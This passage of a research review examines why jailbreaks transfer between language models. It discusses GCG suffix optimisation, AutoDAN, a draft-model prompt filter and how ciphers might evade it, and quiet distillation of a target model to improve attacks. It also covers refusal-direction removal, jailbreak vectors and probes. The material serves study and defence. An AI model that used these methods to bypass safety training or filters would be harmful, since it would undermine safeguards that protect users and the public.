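The Institute's long-term record suggests that filters delay jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies said the team had broken every system it tested, but that the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. He attributes the increase to engineering effort rather than smarter models. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

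Davies also reserves "universal" for a recipe that consistently extracts harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a real project would take. FAR.AI's templates had to work on many separate requests, but the researchers didn't test them on long projects.

Neither the Penligent article nor The Decoder's report covers whether the Institute's jailbreaks of OpenAI's models work on other providers' models. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because part of a jailbreak developed by studying OpenAI's filters is designed to get past those filters and may not work against Anthropic's. The part that persuades the model could still transfer.

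### Optimised strings and the use of open models for practice

Attackers practise on open-weight models because they can try as often as they like without anyone noticing. Some attack programs also need the model's weights. The best known is GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and tries to make the model start its answer in a chosen, compliant way. If x is the full prompt and y is the chosen answer, the program searches for the string that minimises

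L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. The weights allow the program to calculate which tokens are promising to swap. It tries some of those swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

GCG became famous because its strings also worked on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* summarises the original results, in which strings optimised on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. However, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, which may have made strings optimised on it unusually effective against GPT-3.5.

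In 2024, however, Meade and colleagues found that optimised strings transferred poorly between models, which fits what Souly and colleagues saw on newer targets. Automated search remains important, but developers can run it directly on their own models. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

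It is hard to tell from studies that test both readable and unreadable attacks whether the readable ones transfer better. The draft-model paper compares GCG with AutoDAN, a program that evolves more readable prompts. The researchers generated attacks on three large open-weight models and replayed them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. GCG's transfer rate reached 88% on some pairs of models, while AutoDAN's peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%. The researchers conclude that AutoDAN's attacks are more specific than GCG's to the model used to develop them.

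There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. At least one of the small models, OPT-125M, only predicts text and never had safety training, so it has no refusals to overcome. The researchers compared the attack prompts with harmless prompts, but not with the same harmful requests in plain wording. GCG leaves the request readable and adds a string to it, while AutoDAN wraps the request in other text that a tiny model might not follow. GCG may have come out ahead only because its prompts made the request clearer.

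The paper offers some evidence for this explanation. GCG's transfer rate was high throughout the optimisation and did not consistently rise or fall as the program improved its string. If the string had caused the success on the small models, later versions would probably have worked better than early ones. AutoDAN's rate did rise with more steps on some pairs.

AutoDAN's low rates may also partly reflect failures on the large models, because the paper's averages include those prompts too.

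The best evidence on whether people can write attacks against open models and then use them on closed ones comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Attacks found on the open-weight Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the two Claude models, though they often worked on weaker models. The organisers had asked providers to turn their filters off, so filters can't be the only reason that attacks developed on open models fail on closed ones.

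Practicing on an open-weight model therefore seems to be reasonable preparation for attacking a weakly defended service, but poor preparation for a strongly defended one. An attacker can learn whether a prompt is intelligible and whether it can overcome some safety training. But so many prompts break Qwen that success there doesn't show which ones might also break Claude, and testing on a model without filters doesn't show how a company's filters will react.

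### A filter that depends on transfer

In May 2026, the draft-model paper proposed that defenders run each incoming prompt on a very small model first and check its output.

The idea addresses a trade-off between two kinds of filter. A filter that reads only the prompt is fast but can miss a disguised request. Given only the prompt, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 caught just 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama 3 70B. A filter that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model must first write that answer, which wastes time and computing power if the filter then blocks it.

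In the proposed system, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft answers to each prompt. LlamaGuard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt. If it flags at least four drafts (more than 15%), the system refuses without passing the prompt to the large model. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

This reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with using LlamaGuard on the prompt alone. When OPT-125M wrote the drafts, the reduction was 57% for GCG but less than 8% for AutoDAN.

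The system also let through 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than LlamaGuard when LlamaGuard read the large model's full answer. But this figure varied so much between settings, with a standard deviation of 44.7%, that the average means little. The system was clearly faster, detecting an AutoDAN attack on Llama 3 in under a second instead of 101.6 seconds. It accepted 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as LlamaGuard on its own.

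The researchers describe this as turning the transfer of jailbreaks into a defence, though whether it counts as transfer is partly a matter of definition. A draft model without safety training can write something recognisably harmful without sharing the large model's weakness, as long as it can interpret the prompt well enough. That requirement would also explain why the system helped so much more against GCG than against AutoDAN.

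If so, the system is vulnerable to any jailbreak that the large model understands and the small one doesn't. The researchers considered an attacker who optimises a prompt to break the large model while keeping the small model's drafts harmless. They argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they report no test of it. A human attacker could use a cipher instead of optimising a prompt. If some ciphers were too hard for Claude Haiku 4.5, far more would presumably be too hard for a model with 135 million parameters. Its drafts would then be harmless nonsense, and the filter would pass the prompt on.

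## Experiments on model similarity and transfer

A jailbreak may be more likely to transfer between two models that process text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open-weight models, so they could inspect the numbers inside each model and no provider's filter could affect the results.

The set contained seven of Meta's Llama 3 models, seven of Google's Gemma models and six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gave 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini, following StrongREJECT's instructions, scored each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

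The researchers gave all 20 models the same wording and kept the failures as well as the successes. This avoids two weaknesses of the competition data, where participants chose which model to attack and the organisers replayed only attacks that had already worked.

On each model, a prompt has a strength (its average score over the ten answers) and a success score (the highest of the ten). If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.9, the prompt's strength is 0.09 and its success score is 0.9. Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as breaking the target model if its success score was at least 0.5, so this prompt would count even though it usually fails.

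### Measuring how similar two models are

At each layer, a model turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can compare two models by checking whether texts with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because one model may use 2,000 numbers and another 8,000, and there is no reason to expect the fifth number to mean the same thing in both.

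Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They recorded the representation of each prompt four-fifths of the way through the model's layers and found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to it. These links between prompts form a nearest-neighbour graph. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their graphs:

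similarity = links found in both graphs ÷ links found in either graph

For example, suppose we look for only three neighbours of one prompt. The first model's neighbours are {a, b, c} and the second's are {b, c, d}. Two of the four prompts appear in both lists, so the overlap is 0.5.

With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.5 means the two models share about 67 of them. Two models that placed prompts at random would share about one, for a similarity of roughly 0.005. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5.

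They used harmless prompts deliberately. If they had used harmful ones, two models might have looked similar only because both refused the same requests.

The measure comes from work by Huh and colleagues on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which they proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same way of representing the world. If this is right and similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more widely as models improve, assuming safety training and filters stay the same, but these have changed.

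### Predicting which prompts break a second model

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. A value of 1 means that the source's scores perfectly separate the prompts that broke the target from those that didn't, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance.

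The AUROC can differ widely from the transfer rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts work well on the source, but only the five strongest break the target. The AUROC is 1, while the transfer rate is only 10%. If 90 of the 100 prompts break the target regardless of how strong they are on the source, the transfer rate is about 90% and the AUROC about 0.5. An advantage of the AUROC is that it doesn't rise just because the target is easy to break, but an attacker can't tell from it how many jailbreaks will carry over.

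Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair of models. They found no pair with high similarity and a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, so similarity wasn't necessary for transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transferability.

The relationship looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that it strengthens as models get larger. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Six models make 15 pairs, too few to establish a trend. Even the full set contains only 190 distinct pairs (the paper reports 380 because it lists each pair in both directions), and they aren't independent, since each model appears in 19 of them.

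An AUROC can also be high when two models share no particular weakness. Some of the 33 methods probably work poorly on almost every model, and some requests are mild enough that most models will answer them. Both patterns would help the source's scores predict the target's results, which may be why some dissimilar pairs had such high AUROCs.

That doesn't explain why similar pairs did better, but being from the same family might. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are same-family pairs. These tended to have higher similarity scores, which Angell attributed to shared training data and to some models having learned from others. Models in a family probably also share safety training, which could make them refuse and comply in similar ways regardless of their representations. Analyzing only the 133 cross-family pairs would remove much of this problem.

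Capability could have a similar effect. Two small models that can't read a cipher will both fail on every prompt written in it, while two large models may both succeed. If models of similar ability also represent text in similar ways, pairs of them would have higher similarity scores and higher AUROCs, even if neither caused the other.

The researchers also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best. This probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models.

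### What a single judge could hide

Angell and colleagues scored all the answers with the StrongREJECT judge, which they chose partly because weaker judges had made transfer look more common than it was. But any judge can make the same mistake on answers from both the source and the target model.

When the highest of ten scores is used, one mistake by the judge can make a failed prompt look successful. If the judge wrongly passes only 2% of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will count 18% of prompts that never worked as successes. A single mistake changes the average score much less. Adding a second judge from another company would show how much the result depends on using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

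Ten answers can also be too few to detect rare successes. Angell said in his talk that ten is "nowhere near enough" for estimating rare harmful responses. In later work, his group sampled 10,000 answers to each request without using a jailbreak, and some requests produced a harmful answer only once in thousands of tries. The small sample matters less for identifying which jailbreaks work reliably on two models.

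### Similar models with different safety training

A listener at the talk suggested a counterexample to the theory using one Llama model before and after its refusal training. The two versions would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way but react very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that one could construct such cases. His study contained none, because all 20 models had received safety training.

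The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 may be an example of similar models with weak transfer, because public jailbreaks largely stopped working between the two. We can't tell how similar the versions were internally, and a new filter could also explain the change. But a company can make a particular jailbreak stop working without replacing most of what its model has learned. High similarity on harmless prompts therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, even though no highly similar pair in the study showed weak transfer.

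### Training one model to imitate another

Angell and colleagues next tried to make models more similar to see whether transfer would increase too. They used distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student was the source of the attacks, and the teacher was the target.

The student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written in response to harmful requests, because training only on harmless answers tends to make a model stop refusing. (In his talk, Angell gave figures about a tenth as large for both sets.) The researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request during this process, so an attacker who did the same with a commercial model would give the provider little reason for suspicion until the attack.

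The experiment paired models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. In the last pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before training and about 59 after. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training.

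Distillation between two Llama models barely changed their similarity, probably because they were already so similar. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the training instructions, so distillation may increase similarity less on text from other sources.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. They repeated this with several cut-offs for "strong", from 0.5 to 0.9. The average rose during training for all three pairs at every cut-off. Angell called the gains in the smaller models a little marginal, but the gains were larger when Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B.

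In this part of the experiment, distillation made the student a better predictor of which existing jailbreaks would break the teacher. The paper describes this as distillation making the jailbreaks more effective against the teacher. But neither the teacher nor the 10,329 prompts changed, so each prompt worked exactly as well on the teacher as before. Distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student.

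An example from the talk shows how this can happen. AIM, the role-play template from 2023, originally worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned from Llama's harmless answers, it started refusing AIM too. Prompts using AIM would have dropped off the list of strong jailbreaks. Because those prompts rarely worked on Llama, removing them would have raised the list's average success there.

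The student may also have become harder to jailbreak in general, since its training included thousands of refusals. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks that worked on robust models tended to transfer better. If that also happened here, attacks that worked on the distilled student would transfer better to many models, not just to its teacher.

The researchers could check this by training the same student on its own harmless answers or a different teacher's, then testing the student's strongest jailbreaks on the original target. A listener asked whether Qwen had learned its resistance to AIM from Llama or would have gained it from any further training. Angell replied that they didn't have enough evidence to say.

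### New attacks on the distilled models

In a second experiment, the researchers created new attacks on the students. They first disabled a student's tendency to refuse by removing a pattern in its internal numbers, and recorded its answer to each harmful request. Then they used GCG to find a string that would make the intact student give that answer. They did this with each student before and after distillation, and tried the strings on the teacher.

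The strings from the distilled students transferred better at every cut-off, and the improvement was largest for the larger models. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps an attacker, because the strings themselves differed, not only which ones were selected. But the experiment covered only three model pairs, and the attacks were optimised strings rather than human-written jailbreaks.

For human-written jailbreaks, the study shows only that a distilled student model helps an attacker choose among existing ones. An attacker may not need distillation for that, since Shukla and colleagues' program could learn on one company's model which public jailbreaks to use against another company's.

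### Persona jailbreaks and ciphers

In the final version of the study, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. In his talk, Angell used "persona" broadly, for prompts that set up a hypothetical situation, claim authority or give an educational reason for the request. He said that these were the most successful and most transferable of the 33 methods, and that optimised suffixes did less well than the original GCG paper had suggested.

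The researchers' explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. This is plausible because models from every company are trained on huge amounts of ordinary writing, from which they all learn to follow a story or play a role.

However, persona jailbreaks would have transferred more often even if the models had nothing in common, because they succeeded more often. To show that personas exploit something the models share, the researchers would have to compare each class's transfer rate with the rate expected by chance.

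Many ciphers also fail because the model can't read them. In one of Angell's examples, a model misunderstood a request for malware with the vowels removed and explained an ordinary tool for logging in to another computer. More capable models can decode more ciphers, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude, so ciphers may transfer better between today's leading models than they did between these 20.

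Some persona jailbreaks don't transfer well either. According to Angell, AIM worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models and was weak on the rest. Its success varied more from model to model than that of any other method in the set. Someone who tested AIM only on Qwen2.5 7B and one of the Gemma 2 models could easily have concluded that it worked on every model.

Angell suspects that different kinds of jailbreak exploit different weaknesses. For optimised suffixes, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links transfer to how a suffix shifts a model's internal state relative to the direction associated with refusal, and finds that similarity in meaning between prompts only weakly predicts transfer. Angell thinks persona jailbreaks work less straightforwardly, by making the model's training to be helpful compete with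 its training to be harmless. If Angell is right, a single similarity score for two models can't predict transfer equally well for every kind of attack.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on internal numbers

Another study started from a puzzling finding about image jailbreaks, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a model complies with a harmful request. Two studies in 2024 had found that these attacks hardly transferred between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Text jailbreaks, however, can transfer between language models, and researchers have known for years that small pixel changes that fool one image classifier can also fool others.

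Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it enters the model. An input-space attack (they call it "data-space") changes the text or picture that every model receives. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside one particular model. They argue that input-space attacks can transfer readily, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal numbers in the same way.

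They prove this for a very simple model, which turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and combines those numbers using a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The dot means that the model multiplies each number in the representation by the matching weight and adds up the results. A second model can compute the same function with its numbers arranged differently. If a matrix Q describes the rearrangement, the second model's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

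Suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the representation. The first model's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ), which may be completely different.

For example, one model might represent an input as (3, 5) and have weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. A second model stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (5, 3), with weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. If an attacker adds (2, 0) to both representations, the first model's output rises to 5. The second model's representation becomes (7, 3), but its output is still 3.

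Gupta and colleagues also worked out what happens if the second model's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's. On average the attack has no effect on the second model, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. With H numbers in the representation, the typical size of the effect, compared with the effect on the first model, is about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%. An attack on an internal representation of that size would almost never transfer by chance.

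The proof is less informative about text jailbreaks because it assumes that the two models give the same output for every input, in which case an attack on the input has to transfer. Claude and Gemini don't meet this condition. The researchers acknowledge that real networks also differ by more than a rotation, so the argument needs support from experiments.

### Testing the distinction

The researchers began with ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers used to start and run their training. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on those the researchers had attacked. Changes to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer, apart from limited success at the first layer. Making these internal changes larger didn't help, nor did optimising them on up to seven classifiers at once.

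Gupta and colleagues tested language models with soft prompts. A normal prompt consists of words, which the model converts into lists of numbers. A soft prompt supplies the numbers directly, so a program can tune them more finely than text would allow. They trained soft prompts of 80 such lists on one model and tried them on others whose lists had the same length. Across eight models, the soft prompts often jailbroke the model they were trained on but almost never worked on another.

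They then made 12 variants of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model by training it a little further on three datasets. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the original and its variants, and many worked as well on the model they were transferred to as on the one they were made for.

The researchers compared the lists of numbers that the models produce internally for each text, using two metrics. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' lists for the same text point in the same direction, matching the numbers by position. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how similar the relationships between texts are in the two models, even if one model's numbers are rotated relative to the other's.

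| Pair of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Soft prompts transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never |

Some independently developed models therefore had nearly the same pattern of relationships, but soft prompts still failed to transfer between them. These attacks seem to need the numbers themselves to match. The result is somewhat uncertain because soft prompt training was unstable, and success rates varied widely between runs.

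### Why image jailbreaks often failed to transfer

Many vision-language models join a language model to a separate program for processing images. That program turns an image into numbers, and a component called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. Text reaches the language model as words from a fixed vocabulary, but the numbers it receives for an image depend on the particular projector.

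Gupta and colleagues argue that an image jailbreak behaves like an attack on a model's internal numbers, even though the attacker changes only the pixels of the input. The program that adjusts the pixels is in effect tuning the numbers that one model's projector produces. Another model's projector turns the same pixels into quite different numbers, so the attack fails on that model.

Their measurements support this. Just after the projector, no two of the models they compared represented the same images in similar ways. By the final layer, models built on the same language model represented the images very similarly again. The researchers then directly adjusted the numbers after the projector, and these attacks did transfer. An ordinary user can't do this, because a chatbot accepts image files, not internal numbers.

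Text attacks on the same kind of vision-language model could transfer, but they did not always do so. The researchers used GCG to find strings that broke two models at a time, then tried each string on 14 others, without any image. For a single string, success ranged from 0% to 100% across targets. It tended to be higher on targets built on the same language model as the source, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

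The explanation covers only pictures with specially adjusted pixels. A photograph of written instructions, by contrast, would give the same words to any model that could read it. The study also tested only models with separate image components. One of the 2024 studies had found the same failure in models that process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that those models also represent images differently from one another.

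The 2026 version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, describes mismatched components as a natural defence against transfer. The mismatch may help against adjusted pixels, but it doesn't protect against typed jailbreaks.

### Where the two explanations agree and conflict

The two studies tested different attacks and meant different things by "similar", so their results on unrelated models don't necessarily conflict. Angell and colleagues found good transfer between some pairs of dissimilar models, while Gupta and colleagues found almost no such pairs with soft prompts.

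The nearest-neighbour measure ignores rotation, as CKA does. In the example of the two simple models, reversing the order of the numbers doesn't change the distance between any two texts. The models would therefore have identical nearest-neighbour graphs and a similarity of 1, the highest possible, although the attack on internal numbers failed completely. Similarly, two companies' models could be similar enough to share many text jailbreaks and still be unaffected by each other's soft prompts.

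Researchers disagree about why text jailbreaks transfer. Angell and colleagues think that jailbreaks exploit flaws in the representations that models share. Gupta and colleagues think that models trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, even if they represent those inputs differently. On their view, a text jailbreak needs only similar behaviour to transfer, and similar representations may just be a common side effect.

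The distillation experiment can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of similar behaviour. Training the student to copy the teacher's answers made both its representations and its behaviour more like the teacher's, and either change could have improved transfer.

Comparing a model before and after refusal training would be a better test, because the training would change how the model responds to harmful requests but hardly affect how it represents harmless text. A jailbreak's success would probably change too, which would fit the explanation based on behaviour. But the training might also change how the model represents harmful requests, and the nearest-neighbour measure wouldn't detect this because it uses only harmless prompts. It would help to measure similarity on harmful requests and jailbreaks too.

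Angell and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that jailbreaks result from a deeper flaw in representations, not merely from safety training that fails to cover unusual prompts. Models with similar representations often have similar training too, and the study can't separate their effects. The paper's advice to put external filters around models is reasonable either way.

Neither study tested the strongest closed models. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested all came out in 2024, and most are far smaller than a leading commercial model. Gupta and colleagues' text attacks were optimised strings, so their study provides no direct evidence about human-written jailbreaks.

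The Arena's results for closed models fit the two factors that Angell and colleagues identified. Claude Sonnet's attacks succeeded on Claude Opus, as we would expect if similarity matters, and attacks that had broken Opus transferred widely, as we would expect if strength matters. But outsiders can't calculate the nearest-neighbour overlap between Claude and Gemini, because that requires access to both models' internal activations. The two companies could measure it without exchanging models if each ran the same 10,000 harmless prompts and shared only the list of each prompt's nearest neighbours.

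## What happens inside models when jailbreaks succeed

Angell suspects that different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses. Researchers can test this by recording an open-weight model's representations as it processes a jailbreak, then changing them to see whether the model refuses again. Changing the representations can show that a pattern contributes to the jailbreak's success, whereas recording them shows only that the pattern accompanies it.

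### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who found one pattern that largely controlled refusal in the open chat models they tested. They gave each model harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the representations of each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

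The result is a list of numbers. Researchers call it a direction because it points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. To remove it from a representation h, they scale r to length 1 (written r̂) and calculate

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Suppose a model represented each prompt with only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). Then r, the difference between the averages, would be (3, 0), and r̂, which is r scaled to length 1, would be (1, 0). Removing the refusal direction from a new prompt at (5, 2) would leave (0, 2).

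Removing the direction at every layer and every position in the text largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. An ordinary user can't do either, but researchers can measure the direction when a jailbreak succeeds.

Researchers still calculate the refusal direction this way, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Later work has mainly revised the claim that there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with positive weights, also controls refusal.

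*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but adding any of them changed the model's behaviour in much the same way. The paper's explanation is that the categories share a core of internal features, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

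Researchers still disagree about how many directions are involved in refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of removing refusal from open models, cites work on Llama 3 8B in which one direction dominated and smaller ones, including one for role play, adjusted its effect.

Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

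### Reversing one jailbreak with another

If all jailbreaks change a model in the same way, undoing the change that one kind makes should also stop the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, using 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks were readable templates. For each kind that worked, the researchers calculated a jailbreak vector:

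v = average of (representation with the jailbreak − representation without it)

They then took 20 successful examples of each kind and subtracted the vectors, one at a time, while the model processed the prompt and wrote its answer. The average success rate fell from 100% to at most 14%, whichever vector they used, and to almost zero on Qwen. The vector from GCG's unreadable strings stopped every example on the three models where they tried it.

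Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working, and some of the others failed because the answers were garbled. When the researchers also added the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, the models complied with 27% to 93% of the requests, depending on the model and vector, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues also found that the vectors resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every vector subtracts the same plain requests. Let A and C be the average representations of prompts with two different jailbreaks, and B the average for the plain requests. If A, B and C are equally long and have nothing in common (a dot product of zero), the similarity of the two vectors is

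(A − B) · (C − B) / (|A − B| × |C − B|) = |B|² / (2|B|²) = 0.5

So two completely unrelated jailbreaks could produce a similarity in the middle of the reported range.

The same arithmetic makes the steering experiment harder to interpret. Subtracting A − B moves the model towards its representation of a plain harmful request, which it refuses. Subtracting a vector built from a prompt that had never worked as a jailbreak might have the same effect, and comparison with a random vector doesn't rule this out. The collection contained prompts that could serve as controls, such as one that only asks the model to begin with a greeting.

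The experiment shows that a jailbroken model keeps its ability to refuse, and that pushing its representations back can restore refusal after very different jailbreaks. This is useful for defence even if the jailbreaks have little else in common.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a similar harmless one, and used the pairs to calculate a harmfulness direction in the model's activations. Most of the jailbreaks that succeeded made the activations at the end of the prompt match this direction less, but a larger reduction didn't reliably mean more success. A persona jailbreak that worked 97% of the time on Qwen reduced the match relatively little. Templates that buried the request among other writing tasks reduced it most, but they weren't the most successful. Hiding the harm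 is probably only one of the ways jailbreaks work.

### JailbreakScope

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, looked for a mechanism shared by seven attack strategies on five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal representation of a prompt whether the prompt is harmful or safe. On Llama 2 7B, the probes were correct about 99% of the time from roughly the tenth layer on.

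The researchers then applied the probes to jailbreaks. The probes classified most of them as safe in the first ten or so layers, which the researchers take as a sign that the strategies all deceive the model about harm. This is weak evidence, because the probes hadn't yet reached their full accuracy in those layers. In later layers, the results differed by strategy. On Llama 2 7B, the probes classified three strategies that disguise the request with nested fiction, code or rewriting as safe throughout, but classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful by the final layers.

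The team also searched for attention heads (components that move information between words) whose output pushed the model towards words of refusal or agreement. A few heads produced most of this effect. The table shows the activity of the main refusal head and the main agreement head in two models. A value of 1 is the average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on safe requests for the agreement head.

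| Prompts | Llama 2 7B, refusal head | Llama 2 7B, agreement head | Vicuna 7B, refusal head | Vicuna 7B, agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nesting) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG (optimised strings) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

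He and colleagues conclude that all the strategies suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but their figures vary by strategy and model. On Llama 2, GCG didn't affect the refusal head but activated the agreement head, while GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite. ReNeLLM greatly reduced the refusal head's activity on Llama 2 but didn't reduce it on Vicuna, even though Vicuna is based on Llama.

The paper's main evidence for a unified mechanism is a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe's safety score for a prompt and how far the prompt shifted the heads. The two measurements aren't independent, because the paper uses the probe's direction to choose the words of refusal and agreement, then uses those words to find the heads. Some correlation was therefore likely from the start.

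The probe still classified some successful attacks as harmful. Sometimes the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway, and the refusal head became less active as the answer went on. A study that examines only the first word of the answer would miss this. The researchers tested only single prompts, so we don't know whether gradual techniques such as Crescendo work the same way.

He et al. call the mechanism "model-agnostic", but all five models they studied come from the Llama line. The important attention heads were in the same positions in Llama 2 and Vicuna models of the same size. This is good evidence that further training as an assistant left those components in place, but it gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in models from other companies.

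### Predicting success across attack methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They combined 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. (They count 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, and the extra 300 may be the plain requests.) They used probes on the model's representation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

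Probes trained on examples of every attack method predicted new cases with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then tested probes on a method left out of training, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy for three types of probe ranged from 41% to 79% across the five models, compared with 50% for guessing. Only Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, averaged above 70%. They infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

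Accuracy may exaggerate the differences between attacks. The training sets contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the held-out sets seem to have contained all 300 prompts for a method. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best method succeeded only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. A probe could also rank an unfamiliar method's prompts correctly but set the threshold between success and failure in the wrong place. AUROC, which Angell and colleagues used, would avoid this problem because it measures only ranking.

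The researchers also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. Without intervention, the models complied with an average of 21% of plain harmful requests. Shifting their representations towards what one type of probe associated with successful jailbreaks raised this to 41%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to about 5%. The researchers had trained these probes on all the attack types together, so the test shows that the features the probes detected affect compliance, but not that each attack type uses different features. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

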